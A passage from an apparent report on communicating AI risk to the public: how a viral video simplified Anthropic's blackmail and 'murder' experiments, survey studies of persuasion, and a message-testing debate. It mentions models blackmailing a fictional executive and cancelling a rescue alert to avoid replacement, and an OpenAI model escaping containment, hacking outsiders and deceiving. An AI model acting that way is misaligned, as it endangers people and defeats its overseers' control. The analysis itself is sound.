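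The omissions mostly make the result look cleaner. Spartz calls the prompts "totally neutral" and never mentions the emails that ruled out persuasion. He also leaves out the control runs, which would have helped his case because they suggest that the threat of replacement caused the blackmail. He lists "Claude Sonnet" among the most murderous models, although one version of Claude Sonnet was the only model that never cancelled the alert.

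What viewers learn depends heavily on how long they watch. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, the video's reference list, places the claim that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee" at 16 seconds. Spartz first describes an experiment at 39 seconds, and only after nearly ten minutes does he explain the effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested. The list's title also misidentifies the victim, who was a fictional executive, not a researcher.

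Other people then shortened the video again. Asmongold TV's reaction clip, *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, plays Spartz's opening and adds commentary.

| Version | What people learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The whole video | Both scenes, the rates, and how instructions and suspicion of a test changed the blackmail rate | The control runs, the emails that ruled out persuasion, and the model that never cancelled the alert |
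| Its first 20 seconds | A model blackmailed an employee, and a model tried to murder one | That the employee was fictional, and how often any of this happened |
| The title about blackmail | An AI blackmailed a researcher to avoid shutdown | That there was no such researcher, and everything about the set-up |
| The reaction clip's title | An AI tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown | That the scene was simulated and nobody was in danger |

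The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, by Spartz's own account, the video flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The server-room scene gives the word "murder" some support. If a person cancelled a rescue so that a colleague would die and could no longer replace them, many people would call it murder, and Salib does too. Before cancelling the alert, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that this "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe". But the executive, Kyle, did not exist, and models were especially likely to recognise this scene as fake. Adding the three words "in a simulation" would have fixed most of the problem.

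It is less clear that the word caused the video's success. The explanation is plausible because feeds promote videos with titles that people click on. But it comes from Spartz alone, and he does not mention a side-by-side test of the two titles. A new thumbnail or more time could also have helped. 80,000 Hours believes changing titles and thumbnails after launch was crucial for its own videos, but guesses that "grabby" words such as "dark reign" do not necessarily do better.

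### Missing caveats and the case for stories

After 80,000 Hours published a review of its AI in Context video on AI 2027, a reader objected that the video left out three important caveats. First, the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, so people who don't share or trust those intuitions have little reason to accept its conclusions. Second, critics say the forecasting model is built so that the answer is largely fixed, whatever data is put in. Third, the forecast extends a graph by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and some researchers think the graph cannot support such predictions.

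The reader also thought the video implied that most experts agreed with the scenario. In a 2025 survey, 76 per cent of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, the median dates for such systems were 20 to 90 years later than in the scenario. Both surveys are now old for a fast-moving field, so they are weaker evidence about the forecast than they once were. But the complaint was that viewers in 2025 did not hear about the disagreement, and newer results don't change that.

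Most viewers seem not to have minded the omissions. Likes made up 97.3 per cent of the video's ratings, though some commenters called it speculative or alarmist. The high share of likes is weak evidence that the video was balanced, because viewers who have never heard of a caveat can't notice that it was left out.

The makers had good reasons to tell a story. They think viewers kept watching because they wanted to know what happened next and could sit back and listen. Spartz has also moved towards stories, including some about how a superhuman AI might take over. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him as saying that they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Stories can also help people understand the argument. A character who discovers that an AI system has been hiding its aims can make the danger clear before anyone defines alignment. And if other people are going to shorten the argument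 anyway, campaigners may as well choose what to keep.

That is a good defence of leaving out technical detail, but a much weaker one of leaving out how speculative the story is, because a story has to choose one course of events and vivid scenes may make it seem more likely than it is. Saying "This is one group's guess, and many experts expect it much later" takes about five seconds. If the reader described the video accurately, most of the complaint was fair and would have been easy to address.

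### Ways to lose less

Campaigners have several remedies, supported mostly by their own experience. The simplest is to use plain words. Jeffrey Ladish, who warned creators about jargon, told them he had improved by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He introduces himself as an AI researcher and tells them, "I think we might all die," and they usually want to hear more.

Yudkowsky's essay suggests that strangers in a bar would think Ladish was crazy. They didn't, probably because they could ask for the missing steps and had been told that he studies the subject. People who see the same sentence in a clip can't ask anything, so Ladish's success in person may not carry over to clips.

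*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a related question about wording, which analysed answers from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

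When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on every outcome but one, which was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe after reading articles about severe risks from AI, but the results did not settle whether they became more worried about loss of control.

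The results from Hou and colleagues suggest that campaigners should worry more about what they say than about whether "the AI wants" sounds too human. But the study measured opinions and did not test technical jargon or whether readers misunderstood phrases like "the AI wants". The readers were also paid, and anyone who failed a comprehension test was excluded, so they were probably far more attentive than someone scrolling through a feed.

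Another remedy is to use a story to make one technical point. 80,000 Hours favors stories that can convey important ideas over pure explainers. In an example from Spartz's video, a program had to design the fastest creature it could in a simulated world, and it produced a very tall one that fell over. The story takes seconds to tell and answers the question of why anyone would program an AI to misbehave, because nobody programmed the creature to fall. AI in Context's second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", kept people watching for a larger share of its length than the first, but both told stories, so the figures can't show whether stories explain better than plain explanations do.

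Short clips may also do enough if they lead people to something longer. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), by a creator who posts interview clips on TikTok, argues that short videos are useful for introducing the subject, while podcasts and targeted videos can inform specialists or persuade people to act. On this view, a two-minute clip need not contain all six steps. But the benefit depends on how many people continue to the longer material, and the post gives no figures for that.

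The same creator thinks people need to encounter the argument repeatedly. He first heard about AI 2027 in a podcast interview, then read the full scenario while listening to the audio version, and then watched Spartz's animated video and later the one by 80,000 Hours. He understood more each time, and also learned from cutting clips of interviews with one of the scenario's authors, but he still felt he had missed much of the background research.

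This is one person's experience, and he already cared enough to keep going. He also suspects that viewers of AI safety channels tend to subscribe to all of them, and that a fifth video on AI 2027 changes their minds less than a video with a different idea would. If so, much of the repetition reaches people who already know the steps of the argument, while someone new to the subject may see only one clip.

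## What experiments show when people meet the case for AI risk

To test whether the case for AI risk persuades people, researchers usually ask them how likely AI is to cause human extinction, show them an article, video or written argument, and then ask again.

With this design, answers can change for reasons other than persuasion. Most people have never thought about the number, so they guess, and may guess differently a few minutes later. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. It would help to have a control group that answers the same questions twice but sees something unrelated in between. Most tests of the case for existential risk have not had one, and the one team that tried something similar got an awkward result.

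### Articles and videos

An early study came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about such risks. In December 2022 its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of ten groups of 50 read one news article or watched one video about the danger from AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

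Georgiadis also asked people to list events that could cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent of participants added AI to their list afterwards or moved it up. This measure tends to overstate the effect, because anyone who has just read that AI might kill everyone will have AI on their mind. It also leaves out anyone who moved AI down. The change in the average estimate is better evidence because it counts movement in both directions, but neither measure has a control group. One reader warned that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than the public, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

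A follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. After every item, the average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimates rose most after Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, but one of the two smallest rises followed another article in the same magazine, so the outlet can't explain all of the variation. For some items the average rose much more than the median (the middle answer), which suggests that a few people changed their minds a lot and most only a little.

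The Existential Risk Observatory also found that longer articles tended to have more effect, and that longer videos had a slight advantage. But the comparison covers only a few items, which also differed in author, argument and style, so length may not explain the difference. Articles of similar length in Salon and The Washington Post had very different results.

### When people also read the other side

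The experiment in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* started as a casual poll. AI Impacts had written up arguments for AI risk, and two of the people involved wondered whether the ones they found least convincing would also fail to convince the public. The experiment consisted of four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again.

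At first the arguments seemed to backfire. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 left it alone, though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually blamed the layout, which listed counterarguments under each argument. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

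Forty people is a small sample, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so the polls could have differed in other ways. But three people moved down for each one who moved up, which would be unusual by chance. The result matters for social media because a video's comment section can place objections directly underneath it, much as AI Impacts' original layout did. One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument so that people would see how the debate continues, but AI Impacts did not test this.

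One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. If people were judging the arguments on their merits, it should have come last on every measure. It was third worst at raising estimates, but people found it the third most compelling.

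AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. That may be too pessimistic, since most of the real arguments raised estimates more than the music argument did, and the ones the team considered weakest mostly did worst. But participants' ratings of how compelling an argument is seem close to useless. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. A campaign that asks a focus group which script is most convincing could easily choose the wrong one.

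### How the question shapes the answer

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson reports much more impressive numbers from a pilot study of 100 Americans. After a survey that took three minutes on average, including the reading, 79 per cent became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and 81 per cent became more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific.

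Each person read one of four texts. One listed experts who are worried, and another explained how a system that takes its goals literally could come to seek power. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. The story had the largest effect and the explanation of literal goals the smallest, but the differences among the four were small enough to be due to chance.

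Wilson asked participants about their concern only after they had read a text, and relied on them to say whether it had changed. The options were one answer for "less concerned", one for "no change" and three for degrees of "more concerned", so someone who clicked at random would report more concern 60 per cent of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3. Random clicking would average 1.0, and his participants averaged 1.5. They were probably not clicking at random, but the comparison shows how much the choice of answers can inflate a result. Wilson also describes the effect on concern as moderate, but the statistic he uses measures how much results differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people's minds.

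The question researchers ask also affects which arguments appear to work. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst at raising estimates. Wilson's text about worried experts came second of four. A reader of the AI Impacts results offered a plausible explanation. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11. Someone who had said 11 per cent and then learned that experts consider 5 per cent alarming had a reason to lower their estimate. Wilson's participants also read the 5 per cent figure, but he never asked them for a number, so they had no earlier estimate to lower.

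Even the way people enter an estimate can affect their answers. AI Impacts had some participants type a number, others use a slider, and others choose from buttons with ranges such as 5 to 25 per cent. People using sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People using buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, possibly because two of the buttons, for less than 1 per cent and for 1 to 5 per cent, made low answers feel normal.

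A demand effect occurs when participants work out the purpose of a study and answer to suit it. Wilson's direct question makes this likely. *Just the Facts* (2026) offers some reassurance. In that experiment, people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system that tried to talk them out of it. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points, and the researchers could not detect that the warning had weakened the effect. This suggests that persuasion can work on people who know that it is being attempted. It does not show that Wilson's participants were sincere, because people who know the purpose of a survey may also agree out of politeness.

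Hou and colleagues had a better chance of separating the effects of a text from those of the survey. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave a "Doomsday" group of 97 people excerpts from three articles. One passage said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The group became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

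The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. For AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, the figure was 37. A Bayes factor does not measure how much opinions changed.

The result for safety testing is weaker than it looks because participants answered different questions on the subject before and after reading, which may explain some of the drop. The questions about loss of control also changed, and the results there were inconclusive. The questions about society and about the replacement of human workers were the same both times. Other participants read neutral texts and could have served as a control group, but the paper compares the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier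 answers. The evidence favoured little or no change in whether the Doomsday readers expected AI to replace human workers, so the articles did not make them gloomier about everything.

### An hour with a willing audience

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then answered audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

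*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so it jumped by 20 points when the middle answer moved from the range of 40 to 60 per cent to the next one up. Of the 89 attendees, 61 per cent did not change their answer.

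The people who moved were mostly those who said they had known little about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. It also fits the TikTok creator's suspicion, described in the previous section, that a fifth video on the same scenario does little for people who watched the first four. But the top row describes only nine people who raised their estimates, and the bottom row only two who lowered them. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity after the event, and those impressed by Soares might have underestimated how much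 they knew before.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if those who disliked the talk were less likely to answer again, the results would overstate its effect. Soares also co-wrote the paper about his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selection and say that social pressure may have inflated the answers, though the polling was anonymous.

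People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which the researchers take as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It could be, but a good speaker can leave an audience both more worried and more certain whether or not the argument is right.

The studies that asked for a probability both times give a rough comparison:

| Study | What people met | Who they were | Change in average estimate |
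|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | One article or video | 500 people recruited online | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | One article or video | 350 people recruited online | About +4 to +11 points, depending on the item |
| AI Impacts, main poll | One written argument | 500 members of the public | +1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Talk, discussion and questions | 89 people who chose to attend | +6.4 points |

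Longer exposure does not clearly change people's views more. An hour with Soares raised the average about as much as one article or video did. But his audience started at 50 per cent and mostly knew the argument already, so their views had less room to shift. The newcomers at Harvard moved by 12 points, nearly twice the average in the Observatory's first study, though there were only 15 of them.

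The Harvard audience heard objections for much of the hour and still became more worried on average, whereas AI Impacts' participants became less worried after reading objections. One possible reason is that Soares could reply to Kestin, while the written objections went unanswered. If that is the reason, creators may do better to raise an obvious objection themselves and answer it than to hope that nobody mentions it. The difference could also come from the audience, because people who already lean towards a view may be harder to talk out of it.

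### What people say when they disagree

After many conversations, Wilson had the impression that people doubt AI risk because they don't understand it. Some evidence supports this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) But people who worry about a problem tend to read about it, so the concern may have come first. At Harvard, people who knew more about the subject did not start with noticeably higher estimates.

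Moss and Sleegers (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, asked people why they disagreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, they sorted the written explanations of the 31 per cent of respondents who rejected the statement. One person could give several reasons.

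| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% |

Few of these people raised the objections that a fuller explanation answers best. Only 8.8 per cent argued that humans could control AI, including one who did not see why the computer "cannot just be shut off". Two people said that AI has no body. Far more thought that something else was worse or more urgent, often climate change, and this was especially common among younger people. A viewer with this opinion could follow all six steps of the argument, accept that the danger is real, and still rank it below climate change. The people who simply said that AI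 would not cause extinction may have been missing some of the steps, but their answers are too short to tell.

The statement's wording probably caused some of the disagreement. It invites people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Such a person might still support rules for AI. Moss and Sleegers think that comparisons with other threats could provoke a backlash, though they say their data don't establish this. People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Someone who finds the idea ridiculous may cite climate change because that sounds more considered.

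Many respondents seemed to think that nobody needs to worry about AI until it can cause extinction. One said it was hard to believe in the danger when Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Moss and Sleegers suggest explaining why preparation has to begin early, which doesn't require claiming that superintelligence is close. These answers date from 2023, and people who have since seen more capable AI systems may be less likely to respond this way.

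More recent focus groups suggest that a real incident can make the risk seem plausible where warnings fail. In dial tests, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds that the consultancy ran in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

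By August, details of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had become public. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked outsiders and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants who might previously have dismissed the risk as fearmongering now saw it as real.

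The summary gives no figures, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The explanation still seems reasonable, because an incident counters the objections "not yet" and "it's science fiction" in a way that an executive's opinion can't. It is also consistent with *Just the Facts*, in which the AI was much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. None of the other changes they tried, such as making its replies about half as long, clearly weakened the effect.

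Even a convincing incident does not settle every step of the argument for AI risk. A viewer can accept that a model broke out of a test and hacked a company and still doubt that a future system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

### How long any of it lasts

Political scientists have much more experience testing persuasive messages. In controlled experiments, they usually find that a single election advertisement changes people's views very slightly, and that much of the change disappears within weeks. People have firmer opinions about politicians than about superintelligence, so a first encounter with AI risk may change their views more. The effect may also fade faster if nothing in daily life reminds them of the risk.

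The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research that found about half of such effects tend to last. If that holds here, the 6.8-point rise in its first study would shrink to 3.4 points, and the 1.3-point rise in the main AI Impacts poll to less than one. This cannot be checked against their data, because neither group questioned its participants again weeks later. Nor did Wilson, Hou and colleagues, or Kestin and Soares. All their results describe what people said within minutes or hours of meeting the argument.

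None of them tested the material in a real feed either. Participants in a paid survey have agreed to read what they are given, but a person on TikTok can leave after two seconds. 80,000 Hours has tried to adjust for this difference in attention, though the wide range of its estimate suggests how little anyone knows. It guesses that an hour of watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, partly because viewers are more passive.

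Larger experiments have addressed other questions. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which themes work best. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people on whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present problems. The second project used news headlines, which resemble what people see as they scroll, but participants saw them in an online survey.

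Researchers could readily run a better test. They have already used a browser extension to rearrange the posts people see on X, and could use a similar one to add AI safety videos to some people's feeds and unrelated videos to others'. A survey a month later would show whether the two groups differed in their beliefs and in how important they thought the problem was. The sample would have to be large, because most people would scroll past the videos and the average effect would be small.

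A small average may hide a few large changes, as the medians in the Observatory's follow-up suggest. Someone trying to recruit researchers can be content if one viewer in ten thousand is deeply convinced and the rest soon forget the video. But a campaign for new laws needs many voters to stay concerned until they next have a reason to write to a politician or vote, and none of these studies followed anyone for that long.

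## Extinction or nearer harms, and how much alarm

To keep voters worried, a campaign for new laws can warn them that AI may kill everyone, or talk about jobs, children and relationships, which many of them already worry about. Advocates disagree sharply about which approach to use, partly because they want different laws.

### What each side wants to say

Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for emphasizing nearer harms. They think a popular movement built around catastrophic risk would be hard to create and might backfire. They want campaigners to talk about threats to work, dignity, mental health and relationships, then use the resulting pressure to push for laws broad enough to cover severe risks too.

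*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to the field, takes the same side. It compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures in the same period and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest. The residents also had a single local decision to win, which is a simpler goal than a campaign against superintelligence can offer its supporters.

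MIRI and ControlAI prefer to warn openly about extinction. MIRI fears that legislators will settle for a weak compromise, and voters who have heard only about chatbots and homework are unlikely to help prevent that. ControlAI's success with British legislators gives this approach some support, but it won most of them over in meetings, where its staff could answer objections as a video can't.

Speaking plainly may also protect trust. If a group's staff mostly fear extinction but its advertisements mention only jobs, a journalist or an opponent can expose the difference. The message tests on AI risk have not examined how audiences would react to that. AI safety already has a reputation for secrecy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, as saying that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the field's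 stated motives.

Other advocates use nearer harms to draw people towards a larger concern. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would approach parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about a data centre, then lead them to the larger danger. His approach differs from Seismic's because he needs people to end up worried about extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power.

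Engagious built its focus-group script along Sherman's lines. The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then described the Hugging Face attack, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with specific rules. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with men and women on both the left and the right. But it chose the order in advance and does not report trying another, so its results can't show that nearer harms need to come first.

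### Whether nearer harms lead to the right laws

Seismic's strategy depends on laws against nearer harms also helping against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could later help against catastrophic risks because the government would already have inspectors and legal powers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single cause called "the environment", though they say the comparison is not a prediction.

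*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a British example. Molly Russell, a teenager, died after Instagram's software showed her harmful content. The press first covered her death as a story about children and social media, but the coroner found that online content had contributed to it, which turned attention to how companies design their platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act followed. Its duties reach well beyond the original case, and the regulator can extend them. The essay describes the idea that such laws overlap with the ones needed for advanced AI as its least proven claim.

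The strategy could also fail in the way MIRI fears. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might respond with age limits or parental controls and consider the matter closed. Even the better laws may miss the main problem. Inspections for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not test whether it resists being shut down, and a company could pass all of them while working on superintelligence.

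Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a populist movement would take on everybody's complaints and drop the issue of extinction. He told Transformer that non-experts may lack the background to contribute usefully, and he would rather not build a popular movement at all. He thinks AI safety's main assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could destroy both. McCoy replies that Congress will deal with AI in any case, and that the law will reflect whichever organised groups turn up. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht with approval and agree that a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety would be a mistake, but they conclude that campaigners should build a broader one.

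Evidence from Engagious supports Seismic's case for moderate laws. In the July round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures in the August script included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on AI chips. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules. Campaigners who want these measures may not need to convince anyone about extinction, but those who want to prohibit superintelligence probably do, since a threat to some jobs gives people little reason to ban a technology.

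### Seismic's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which themes would make people act. They weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.

It used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

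Suppose someone sees messages about jobs, inequality, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the best and extinction as the worst. Those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only inequality against weapons undecided. Each person sees each message about three times on average, so each message appears roughly 3,500 times across the whole survey, which is enough to rank all 18 quite precisely.

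The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide the result by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people picked it as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times, it would score (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.14. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often.

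MaxDiff has real advantages over asking people to rate each message from one to five, because many people give everything a four. Here they have to choose. The results by theme were:

| Theme | Overall result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the most consistent scores | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
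| Inequality | Often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Often picked as least persuasive, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

According to the preprint's main text, existential risk came last or second to last among the themes in most groups, and fourth among the youngest adults. The abstract less carefully describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics", and Transformer repeats that claim. Fourth is still a poor result, but the exception matters to advocates because the youngest adults are heavy users of the platforms where advocates post videos.

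The result for weapons fits Seismic's explanation less well. AI that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction is a catastrophic risk, and few Americans have any personal experience of such weapons. Yet messages about this risk did better than those about inequality and mental health. The preprint suggests that worries about global security raised the scores. Perhaps people can take an enormous danger seriously if it is already familiar to them.

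### What the ranking can and can't show

MaxDiff measures which message people pick when they see several side by side, so its scores are relative. Some theme would come last even if all 18 messages moved people deeply, and some message would come first even if none of them moved anybody. The test doesn't show what any message changes, because nobody answered questions about their views before and after reading one.

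This gap could easily affect the ranking. A message about jobs may rank high because people already agree with it, in which case hearing it again might change very little. A message about extinction may rank low because it is new and strange, though it could teach people more. Participants in the AI Impacts polls rated an argument about music production as one of the most compelling reasons to fear AI, so such rankings call for caution.

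Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy message could pull down its average. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that without it the theme's average rises to zero. Better wording might also have helped existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

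Two of the preprint's four co-authors work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four work in advocacy, communications or policy, and the preprint recommends the strategy Seismic already pursues. This doesn't make the result wrong, and they list many of the study's limitations. But they chose the themes and wrote the messages, so it would be useful for a group that favours speaking plainly about extinction to run the same test with its own wording.

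The test also took place before the incidents of summer 2026. In September, Fortune (2026) attributed the viral spread of a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, partly to the people who backed him. They included Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The spread of the warning is evidence only of attention, but it suggests that extinction can hold the public's interest under some conditions, and a new message test might give a different ranking.

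### From picking a message to taking action

A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. The group registered its plan in advance. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

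In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said it wanted to do such a study because polls kept finding that most people worried about AI and supported regulation, but few of them joined campaigns or protests. It planned to compare harms by their effect on both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a group.

The trial agreed with Seismic about extinction but not about much else:

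| Theme | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States | Social Change Lab, United Kingdom (index out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Children | High | Not tested separately |
| Existential risk | Lowest | 14 |

The index appears to set the strongest theme at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act on extinction. The essay gives no figures for how many people in each group signed the petition. Its numbers are second-hand, and it misdescribes one of the explanations in the Seismic preprint, so the numbers may contain errors too. But two teams in different countries, using different methods, both found that extinction ranked last, which is better evidence than either result alone.

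The top of the list is much less certain. The theme that won in Britain was not one of Seismic's six, so "jobs and children work best" may partly reflect which themes Seismic tested. Jobs also did worse when the question was about action. Seismic's focus groups may explain this, because participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of asking a politician for help. A campaign about jobs therefore has to persuade people both that the problem exists and that it is political.

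### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail, drawn from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experiments on AI.

One explanation, that people avoid thinking about death, is open to doubt. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, so they play down or reject the message. If this effect were strong, reading that AI might kill everyone should not make people more worried, but in most of the tests described in the previous section it made them somewhat more worried. The theory itself is also disputed, because a group of laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and found no effect.

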